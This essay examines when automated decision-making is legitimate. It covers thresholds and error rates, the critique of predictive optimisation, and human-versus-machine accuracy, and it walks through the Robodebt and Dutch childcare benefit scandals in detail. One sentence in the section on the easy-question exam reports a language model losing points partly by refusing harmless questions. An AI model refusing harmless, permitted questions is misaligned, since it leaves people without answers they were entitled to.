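# Automated decision-making in foresight studies: when is it legitimate to let a machine decide?

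## What is an automated decision, and why do foresight studies ask about it?

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make a decision, or to produce an output that largely settles it. Banks use it to grant or refuse loans, public agencies to work out who qualifies for a benefit, and employers to shortlist job applicants. The person whose loan, benefit or job is at stake is the decision subject, and the organisation that uses the system is the deployer. When software only advises a person who makes the decision, it is called decision support.

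Some definitions of ADM are narrower. Levitina (2024) reserves the term for decisions made exclusively by automated means, without direct human intervention. In *Recruitment rewired*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, counts only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

Organisations misjudge whether their own decisions meet the narrow definition, even though its wording is clear. Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about their recruitment software. Most of them thought they were using decision support, according to a summary of the findings by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement.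 These employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not show how common this is among employers generally. It suggests, however, that an organisation can automate a decision without noticing, which is a good reason to also count outputs that "largely settle" the matter as automated decisions.

### From an application to a decision

When a bank automates loan decisions, an applicant reports her income and debts, and the bank adds her record of paying on time. Software combines these facts into a score for how likely she is to repay. The bank lends only to applicants who score above a threshold it has chosen, and the software then releases the money or sends a refusal. With decision support, a loan officer would review the score and the rest of the file before that last step and decide for herself.

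Whether an applicant gets a loan depends on the bank's threshold as well as her score. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt use a simplified bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. If *p* is the probability that an applicant repays, the expected profit on her loan is 300*p* − 700(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than 0.7. A bank that only wanted to be right as often as possible would lend to everyone above 0.5, the threshold that the textbook chapter *Classification* derives for when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would therefore get a loan from the second bank but not the first, even though both gave her the same score.

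A false positive is a case that the system flags but shouldn't, and a false negative is one that it should flag but misses. If the bank's system flags likely defaulters, a false positive is a refusal to someone who would have repaid, and a false negative is a loan to someone who defaults. (Some authors treat repayment as the thing to detect, which swaps the labels.) Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The Philadelphia Fed describes how a lower credit-score threshold in low- and moderate-income areas lets more of the creditworthy people there get credit but also leads to more defaults. As long as the scores of good and bad payers overlap, which Wattenberg and colleagues consider usual, no threshold eliminates both errors. The bank sees the defaults in its accounts but never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

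Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can hide much of this. If 50 out of 1,000 applicants would default, a system that approves everyone is 95% accurate but catches none of the defaulters. It is more informative to report two separate error rates, the share of good payers the system flags and the share of defaulters it misses.

People also make choices before any score exists. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, lists some of them, including which years and regions the data should cover, which cases to drop as outliers, and which algorithm to use. Analysts often leave these choices unstated, even though they can change the result. Meyer cites an experiment in which 29 teams received the same data and were asked whether football players with darker skin get more red cards. About two-thirds of the teams found a significant effect, and the rest did not. A loan model involves similar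 choices, so a bank's score depends partly on its analysts' judgement.

### Three ways to automate

The loan example leaves open where the rule for scoring people comes from. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three forms of automation, roughly by the source of the rule.

In the simplest form of automated decision, which involves no machine learning, people write the rule and programmers turn it into code. A benefits agency, for example, has a policy on who is eligible, and its software checks each claim against that policy. The benefit is that the program applies the rule the same way every time. The danger is that written policies are often vague, and a programmer who has to resolve the vagueness ends up making policy without the authority to do so. A claimant's circumstances also count only if someone thought to include a field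 for them.

Where people have relied on judgement and there is no written rule to encode, developers instead train a model to imitate past human decisions. An automated essay grader, for example, learns from essays that teachers have marked and is meant to give new essays the marks that teachers would have given. This can even out the differences between strict and lenient markers. But the model may use different criteria from the teachers. Good writers tend to use a more sophisticated vocabulary, so a model that rewards long words will agree with teachers fairly often without checking whether the essay makes sense. The trained model will also reproduce whatever was objectionable in the teachers' marking.

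In the remaining form, which the three authors call predictive optimisation, an algorithm learns the rule from outcomes. A lender, for example, has an algorithm work out from past borrowers' records which facts predict repayment and how much weight each should get. Repayment is the target variable, the measurable outcome that the model is trained to predict. Much of the argument about what makes a good decision then becomes an argument about which target to choose. A university that admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades has chosen a target that favours people who take easy courses and leaves out everything else that admissions officers look for. The computer automates the making of the rule, which a clerk with a printed points table could then apply.

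The boundary between learning from outcomes and imitating people is blurry. If an employer trains a model to predict who will be a good employee, and measures this by managers' ratings, the model is learning the managers' opinions. Barocas and his co-authors suspect that many apparently objective targets also reflect people's opinions.

General-purpose language models, which produce text in response to written instructions, fit the scheme less well. A deployer can give such a model a policy and a case and ask for a verdict. According to *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a new decision task then requires only a prompt and a list of options, with no purpose-built classifier. Its method derives the decision from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations of the prompt. These probabilities still provide a score, but nobody has to train the model on loans or benefits to get it.

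From the outside, this looks like a written rule in software, but it lacks the consistency that makes coded rules attractive. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) points out that changing the tone of the input or the order of the rules in the policy can change the outcome. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) adds that a model given only a high-level policy often relies on surface associations with keywords, learned in its initial training on general text. That is closer to imitation, except that the deployer has not chosen whom to imitate. The text may well include biased past decisions, a concern that *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) raises about the use of language models in immigration cases.

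The same model can also serve as a predictor. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the researchers ask a model which outcome is most likely for two candidates, then tell it that it is the "final decision-maker" and ask what the outcome should be. A few words of the prompt separate a prediction from a decision. A language model in this role is perhaps best described as a written rule applied with imitated judgement of uncertain origin. Some proposed remedies move it back towards explicit rules. *Policy-as-logic* translates the policy into formal logic, and *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* adds a "playbook" of exceptions and violations, learned from 240 to 480 labelled examples, in which each rule includes the conditions where it does not apply. Larger and newer models also help. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), they picked the clearly better-qualified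 candidate more often, though still not every time.

### Where the person stands

Writers on automation describe the human role as in, on or out of the loop. A person *in* the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, as when an officer at the bank signs off every loan. A person *on* the loop supervises a system that is already deciding and can step in, as when an officer watches the flow of approvals and can halt it. With the human *out of* the loop, no person takes part in individual decisions, so the bank approves loans without an officer. In *Automated decision-making*, an article in the journal *Foresight*, Ivanov (2022) asks what features of a decision should determine the choice among these arrangements.

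The term "human in the loop" has more than one meaning. *AI under supervision*, from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, applies it both to the doctor who uses a system for a first assessment of an X-ray and to the worker who cleans the system's training data. The worker never sees a case, so someone subject to a decision can learn little from the term alone about who looked at her file.

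A person who signs off on a decision may not be the one making it. Meyer asks whether a credit decision is a human decision if the bank employee has the system's output and no independent information about the applicant. In his view, she can contribute meaningfully only if she knows something that isn't in the output. She also needs several minutes to think carefully about each application, while an algorithm can process thousands an hour, so a bank that wants real human decisions has to handle far fewer applications or hire far more people.

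### Why foresight studies ask

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform present choices. The wider academic field, futures studies, explores possible, probable and preferred futures, along with the worldviews behind them. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Using the future* bases strategic foresight on the premises that many futures are possible and that today's choices can influence which one comes about.

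A forecast, unlike a foresight exercise, states how likely a particular future event is, based on past and present data. "There is a 70% chance that most consumer loans will be decided without a human by 2035" would be a forecast. A foresight exercise on the same subject might start with two open questions, such as whether lenders will have to give reasons for refusals and whether a few suppliers or many will provide the software. Crossing the possible answers in a grid produces four scenarios, and the participants then ask which of today's plans would still work in each. Scenarios are not predictions, and an exercise must always include more than one.

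The loan score is a small forecast, and it shares a limitation with many larger ones. *Classification* notes that the standard mathematics assumes a prediction cannot influence the outcome it predicts. In practice it often does. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may give her extra help that keeps her enrolled. Foresight starts from the idea that predictions can change outcomes, so it has reason to study systems that act on their own predictions about millions of people.

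Timing also matters, because deployers choose now what to delegate and many of the effects arrive later, when they may be hard to undo. One effect is loss of skill. Meyer describes the risk that medical staff who mainly respond to a system's indications stop making independent judgements and get worse at them, which would leave a hospital with fewer people able to take the task back. Another is dependence on suppliers. About 100 firms completed the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of financial firms. Of the respondents, 80% had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. Yet firms already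 relied heavily on outside technology. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, and only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems.

There may be little time to deliberate. The FCA's *Mills Review* began in late 2025 with a question about 2030, and found that firms were moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them while the review was still under way. Experts canvassed for Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* were split over how much control people will keep over essential decisions.

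Debates about such systems often confuse four questions that need different kinds of evidence. Whether a system is *accurate* depends on how often its outputs match the target variable and which errors it makes. Whether it is *lawful* depends on the rules where and when it is used. Whether it is *accepted* depends on public opinion, which a survey can measure. Whether it is *legitimate* is a moral question about whether the deployer may hold this power over people at all.

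Public acceptance, legality, fairness between groups and legitimacy do not always coincide. The people the ICO surveyed were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs, but many of the employers doing the filtering probably lacked safeguards that the law requires. A company that chose staff by the colour of their shoes might break no law, since private firms are often free to decide arbitrarily, but few applicants would think it had treated them properly. Making a facial analysis system work equally well on every racial group does not address objections to its use for oppression. For this reason Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan want the question of legitimacy settled before questions about fairness between groups. They also observe that institutions need people to believe in their legitimacy to function. This belief, known as perceived legitimacy, can be mistaken, because the public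 may trust a system that no one had the right to impose, or reject one that is defensible.

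## Do machines decide better than people?

For about seventy years, researchers have compared people's predictions with those of formulas, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. This is strong evidence about accuracy but weaker evidence about decisions, because a good decision also needs the right goal and an action that serves it.

### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared clinicians, who weigh the facts about a person in their heads, with statisticians, who put those facts into a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had used both methods to predict, for example, who would succeed in training or reoffend after release. In all but one, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinician.

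Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Formulas also outperformed experienced clinicians. Clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

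Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but a friend knows that he has just broken his leg, the friend should ignore the formula. The later results suggest that experts seldom have such knowledge, or can't tell when they have it.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that on a range of tasks, a well-designed formula that a person can work out by hand is about as accurate as machine learning. Much of machines' advantage over people may therefore come from applying a sensible rule consistently, which doesn't require a computer.

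### Bail in New York

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on what the judge predicts the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict who would fail to appear in court, and compared it with the judges.

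The comparison is difficult because jailed defendants have no chance to miss a court date, so nobody knows whether they would have done so. This is called the selective labels problem. Banks face it too, because they never learn which of the applicants they refused would have repaid. Judges also see things that the file leaves out, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and may have jailed some people for good reasons that the model can't detect. The researchers would therefore have risked error by assuming that jailed defendants would behave like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record.

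The researchers got around much of this by using differences in how strict judges are. Cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and the strict judge 80. The model takes the lenient judge's 90 and "jails" the 10 with the highest predicted risk. The researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, and they know what everyone in both groups did because a judge released them all. The groups have to be the same size because jailing more people would by itself reduce missed court dates.

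In one simulation, the model could reduce crime, which here mainly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. Or it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. The judges did especially badly with the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

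These figures come from simulated decisions, and the largest ones depend partly on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved. Judges may also care about things other than court attendance. For example, a judge may correctly predict that a defendant is risky but release him because he is the only carer of a small child.

Later work has tried to separate mistakes from differences in values. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, as Courthouse News reports. This is a minimum, so other judges may make them too. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new techniques for handling selective labels, which Ben-Michael and colleagues developed to improve on the rules of thumb that evaluators now use.

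### What newer systems can do

Medicine provides some of the most impressive recent evidence. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests, each with an estimated cost. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

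MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the three likeliest diseases, another picks the tests, a third looks for flaws in the favoured diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, pursued nerve disorders and missed the correct diagnosis. MAI-DxO connected the symptoms with the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. However, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that most of the system's ability seems to come from the underlying models, with the panel adding to it.

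The comparison probably favors the machine on the hardest cases, because specialists or teams normally handle such patients and the study tested neither. The physicians also worked without the system, so the results don't show how well the two would do together. Journals publish cases because they are remarkable, so the 304 cases can't show how often MAI-DxO would find a rare disease in someone with an ordinary complaint. The emergency cases are more informative about everyday practice. But the study tested diagnosis in a simulation and did not establish whether patients would be healthier as a result (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

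An average score is also a poor measure of whether a system will get the same case right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The study put each question to a model six times and estimated how often the model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

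The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get each question right in all 16 tries. The gaps between models also widened under this stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points over 16, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

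If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

These two kinds of error would affect the people subject to the decisions differently. If a model always gets a certain kind of case wrong, a claimant with a valid case of that kind would lose however often she applied. If the model's answers vary, two people with identical files could get opposite answers, which *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats as a form of arbitrariness. Some of the wrong answers came from models that solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail,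 which should worry an agency that handles unusual cases.

The exam does not show that people are more reliable. Individual people got about 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models did on a single try, and the researchers didn't test whether a person would give the same answer again. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which matters less to a deployer whose files contain only text.

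### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

A system can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a benefits agency screens 100,000 claimants, 1% of whom are committing fraud. Its software flags 90% of the claimants committing fraud and 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 people who are committing fraud and 4,950 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
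|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, or about 15%. In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) call this share the system's precision. It is low because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so the 5% of honest claimants who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of fraudsters who are caught. As in the loan example, overall accuracy hides the problem, because the software classifies 95% of all claimants correctly.

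If 10% of claimants were fraudulent, the same software would flag 9,000 guilty people and 4,500 innocent ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. An agency therefore can't assume that precision measured in one region will hold in another with less fraud. With fraud at 1%, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% for even half of the flags to be right.

How useful the software is depends on what the agency does with a flag. If the agency checked 5,850 claimants at random, it would expect to find only 58 or 59 fraudsters, so the software is about 15 times better than chance at choosing whom to check. But if the agency treats each flag as proof and demands money back, it wrongs 4,950 people, and governments have made mistakes of this kind. A human investigator with the same error rates would do no better on the same 100,000 files. But software is cheap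 enough to run on everyone, while human investigators are expensive, so an agency is likely to send them only files that already look suspicious, among which fraud is more common.

### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues object to using predictive optimisation to make decisions about individuals. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples and studied eight important ones. The paper describes seven flaws that undermine developers' claims that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient, and that better engineering can't easily fix.

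The most important flaw is that a good prediction may not show which action would help. Suppose a college can tutor only one of two students. One has an 80% chance of dropping out because she plans to move to another city, and tutoring would reduce that to 79%. The other has a 40% chance because he is failing mathematics, and tutoring would reduce it to 15%. If the college used a model that perfectly ranked students by risk, it would tutor the first student, although the second would benefit far more. The college needs to know how much tutoring changes each student's chances, which records of who dropped out don't show.

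The decision can also change the predicted outcome, as when higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend or a higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default.

Kleinberg and several co-authors argued in an earlier paper that many policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella just needs to know if it will rain, since the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem of this kind. Even bail requires more than a prediction. Jailing defendants stops them from skipping court, but a court could also help them turn up, and a risk score doesn't show who would respond to such help. The bail study shows that a model can choose whom to jail better than judges can, but it doesn't show whether jail was the right response to a high risk of missing court.

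Another flaw is that the target variable may not be what the deployer cares about. The paper compares the two for each of the eight systems it examines, four of which appear here.

| System | What the deployer wants to know | What the model predicts | What the prediction decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear | Release or bail amount |
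| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Navigate | School dropout | Varies, for example enrolment until next autumn | Which students get extra support |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Entry to a programme for high-risk patients |

Re-arrest, for example, is a poor measure of crime, because the police miss many offences and watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. ImpactPro's target caused a similar problem. Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill white patients, and the software underestimated their needs. The usual lesson is that the developers should have chosen a better target. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suggest in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that the health system may really have wanted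 to cut costs, in which case the model served its deployer's goal well and the problem was the goal itself.

Models also learn from one population and then make decisions about another. Developers trained the Public Safety Assessment, a US pre-trial tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Past decisions can also distort what a model learns. One hospital model learned that asthma patients were at lower risk of readmission, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that relied on that prediction to withhold care would have endangered those patients.

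Some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. COMPAS was no more accurate at predicting reoffending than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a simple formula using two facts about the defendant was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. The health technology company Epic claimed that its sepsis prediction tool would score a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 2021 study found that it did so only 63% of the time, and Epic later stopped selling the tool's one-size-fits-all version.

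When groups reoffend at different rates, more data won't make an imperfect prediction tool treat them equally in every respect. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A tool catches 60% of reoffenders in both groups, and 60% of its flags are right in both. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who won't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it correctly flags 120 and wrongly flags 80 of 800, a rate of 10%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first. A developer can equalise the false positive rates only by making the tool unequal in some other respect, and statistics can't settle which kind of equality matters most.

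People also change their behaviour to suit the model. Borrowers open credit cards they don't need to improve their scores, and those who know how the system works gain most. One proposed formula would have allocated kidneys by how long patients were expected to live after a transplant. This would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because earlier kidney failure would have improved their chances of a transplant. Mistakes are also inevitable, so people need explanations and appeals, and providing these takes much of the staff time that automation was supposed to save.

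Wang and colleagues found evidence of all seven flaws in every system they studied, but much of it is partial. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for every flaw is partial or circumstantial. They attribute this partly to secretive companies and a lack of research. Such secrecy and lack of research are a good reason to make developers prove their claims, but they don't establish that the systems fail. In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the developer must justify each use. In the abstract of the final paper (2024), they make the narrower claim that these concerns cause it "to fail on its own terms".

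### Compared with what?

Defenders of automation can reply that the human process has most of the same flaws. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the bail study, describes judges who treat similar defendants very differently from one another and who are individually inconsistent from day to day. Judges also never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released, and they too have to guess which action will help. An objection that applies equally to both is not a reason to prefer the person, but it could be a reason to change the decision itself, for example by offering defendants help instead of choosing whom to jail.

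Rules that people write often fail too. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on how US housing authorities set priorities for assistance. The authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and rarely gave reasons, although helping those households seems closer to the programme's basic purpose. To build a model, they would at least have had to name a target, which others could then dispute. Wang and colleagues accept much of this criticism but reply that an agency is free to test its written rules.

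Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think a model should be compared with an institution's whole decision process, not with a lone decision-maker. Banks, universities and public agencies don't usually let one employee decide as she pleases. They have written criteria, several people with defined roles, and ways to correct mistakes, because individuals are biased and inconsistent. A model that beats the average loan officer may still be worse than the whole lending process if it replaces the safeguards along with the officer. This seems right, but a deployer could also keep the safeguards and replace only the officer's judgement, although that would save less.

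The alternatives matter too. Wang and colleagues concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, leaves its problems unsolved or causes other serious harm. They suggest several options that deployers tend to overlook. A college could set a minimum standard and draw lots among the applicants who meet it, which would be more honest than ranking them by small differences in a weak prediction. An agency could use simple written categories, perhaps defined with the help of statistics.

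The case for machines is strongest where a correct answer already exists and someone can check it, as with a diagnosis. It is weaker where the answer depends on what a person will do over the next two years, because events that haven't happened yet will affect it. Better AI may extract more from the same case file, but it can't extract information the file doesn't contain. MAI-DxO's success at diagnosis is therefore little evidence that a similar system would be good at choosing whom to investigate for child maltreatment.

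Deployers could settle more of this by measuring results directly. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) want researchers to study automated systems as interventions in people's lives as well as predictors. Their paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, includes all four critics of predictive optimisation among its many authors. A college could randomly assign some departments to have a model choose which students get tutoring and others to have advisers choose, then compare how many students stay. That would take longer than checking the model against old records, but it would show whether the students were better off.

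## What has happened to people when decisions were automated?

Few organisations that automate decisions have run trials of that kind. Most of the evidence about how automated decisions affect people comes from public inquiries, court cases and journalism, which concentrate on disasters. These cases show in detail how automation goes wrong, and often whether the software or the policy behind it caused the damage, but they can't show how often automation goes wrong.

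### Robodebt: a wrong rule applied to hundreds of thousands of people

Australia pays income support to unemployed people, students and some parents every fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in that fortnight, and the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. From 2004, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual earnings that employers declare to the tax office. This produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The department could investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. An officer examined the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, got information from the employer.

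In 2015 the government approved a cheaper method, which became known as Robodebt. Software sent letters telling people to explain the discrepancy online. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't document her earnings for each fortnight, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as her real earnings. If that was more than she had reported, she could owe the government money. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, nearly 40 times as many as before.

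Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and receives Newstart, the unemployment benefit of the time, from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. This example uses the late-2017 rates throughout, as given in YourLifeChoices' *newstart rates and thresholds 20 september*. A single person without children got $538.80 a fortnight. The first $104 of earnings did not reduce the benefit, but each dollar between $104 and $254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above $254 by 60 cents. The Australian tax year starts in July, so her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the software spreads this over 26 fortnights.

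| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $538.80 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $16.20 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $522.60 |

With earnings of $1,000, the benefit falls by 0.50 × 150 + 0.60 × 746 = $522.60. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $6,793.80, and the 10% penalty that the system often added brings it to $7,473.18, although she owes nothing.

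Much the same happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full time for the first half of a tax year and then received a student benefit. Uneven incomes like hers were common. Peter Whiteford analysed the department's data for the later public inquiry and summarised his results on Austaxpolicy. He found that only about 5% of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income over the whole year. Among young people on benefits, the share was less than 3%. Most people with variable incomes had fortnights when their income differed from their average by more than $200.

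People inside the government knew about the problem before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which based entitlement on each fortnight's income. The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a pilot that year suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong.

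The checks that should have stopped the scheme failed. Complaints surged in late 2016, and Glenn investigated. He criticised the confusing letters and the difficulty of finding old payslips, but concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department). About 20% of the people contacted owed nothing. Glenn rejected press reports that called this an error rate, because the old manual reviews had given a similar figure. But the 20% left out everyone who owed nothing and failed to prove it, the group that averaging harmed. The inquiry later found that officials had deceived the Ombudsman's office. Tribunals also ruled against averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes, but the department continued to use it.

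The scheme collapsed in 2019, when Amato took a test case to the Federal Court and the government admitted that her debt was unlawful. By then the department had withheld benefits, seized tax refunds and sent debt collectors after people. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. The inquiry knew of several people who died by suicide after being accused under the scheme of owing money.

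The consequences of robodebt continued into 2026. In March, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six officials and politicians investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while that department was preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation in June. The broadcaster SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of about $3,800 each.

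The software did what its designers wanted. People chose the averaging rule, made recipients disprove the debts, and hid the legal advice. From July 2015, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies while programmers built the automated version. Automation increased the scale. Without it, the department couldn't have afforded to pursue hundreds of thousands of people, and officers reviewing individual files would have had more chances to notice that someone had only worked for half the year. The scheme involved no machine learning, so a more accurate model would not have prevented it.

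### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt hit people whose earnings varied, whoever they were. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's suspicions fell more heavily on people with foreign backgrounds.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks their claims later. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that officials were not told why a score was high. They could stop the payments during a review and demand documents, often without saying which ones were missing. If a parent had made even a small mistake, such as not paying part of her own share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the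 whole year's allowance. Many families received bills for tens of thousands of euros.

The scandal came to light through a group of about 300 families who used the same childcare agency in Eindhoven. The tax authority stopped their allowances in 2014 because it suspected the agency of fraud. A lawyer for the families, Eva González Pérez, fought the decisions, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the authority had treated the parents unfairly. Journalists and two members of parliament then uncovered similar cases across the country. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* that December, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

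The risk model was only one source of suspicion. In the Eindhoven case, human fraud investigators picked out the agency and treated all its customers as suspects. The ruinous bills came from the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Under that rule, parents would still have gone bankrupt over trivial mistakes even if the model had been perfectly fair. If the authority had reclaimed only what each parent owed, the biased model would still have subjected some groups to more checks, which is discrimination, but far fewer families would have lost their savings or homes.

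### A city that tested its system and stopped

Amsterdam tried to show that a city could detect welfare fraud fairly. Its system, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications. It used municipal records including addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, according to Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. Staff investigated applications with high scores, so no one was denied a benefit because of a score alone.

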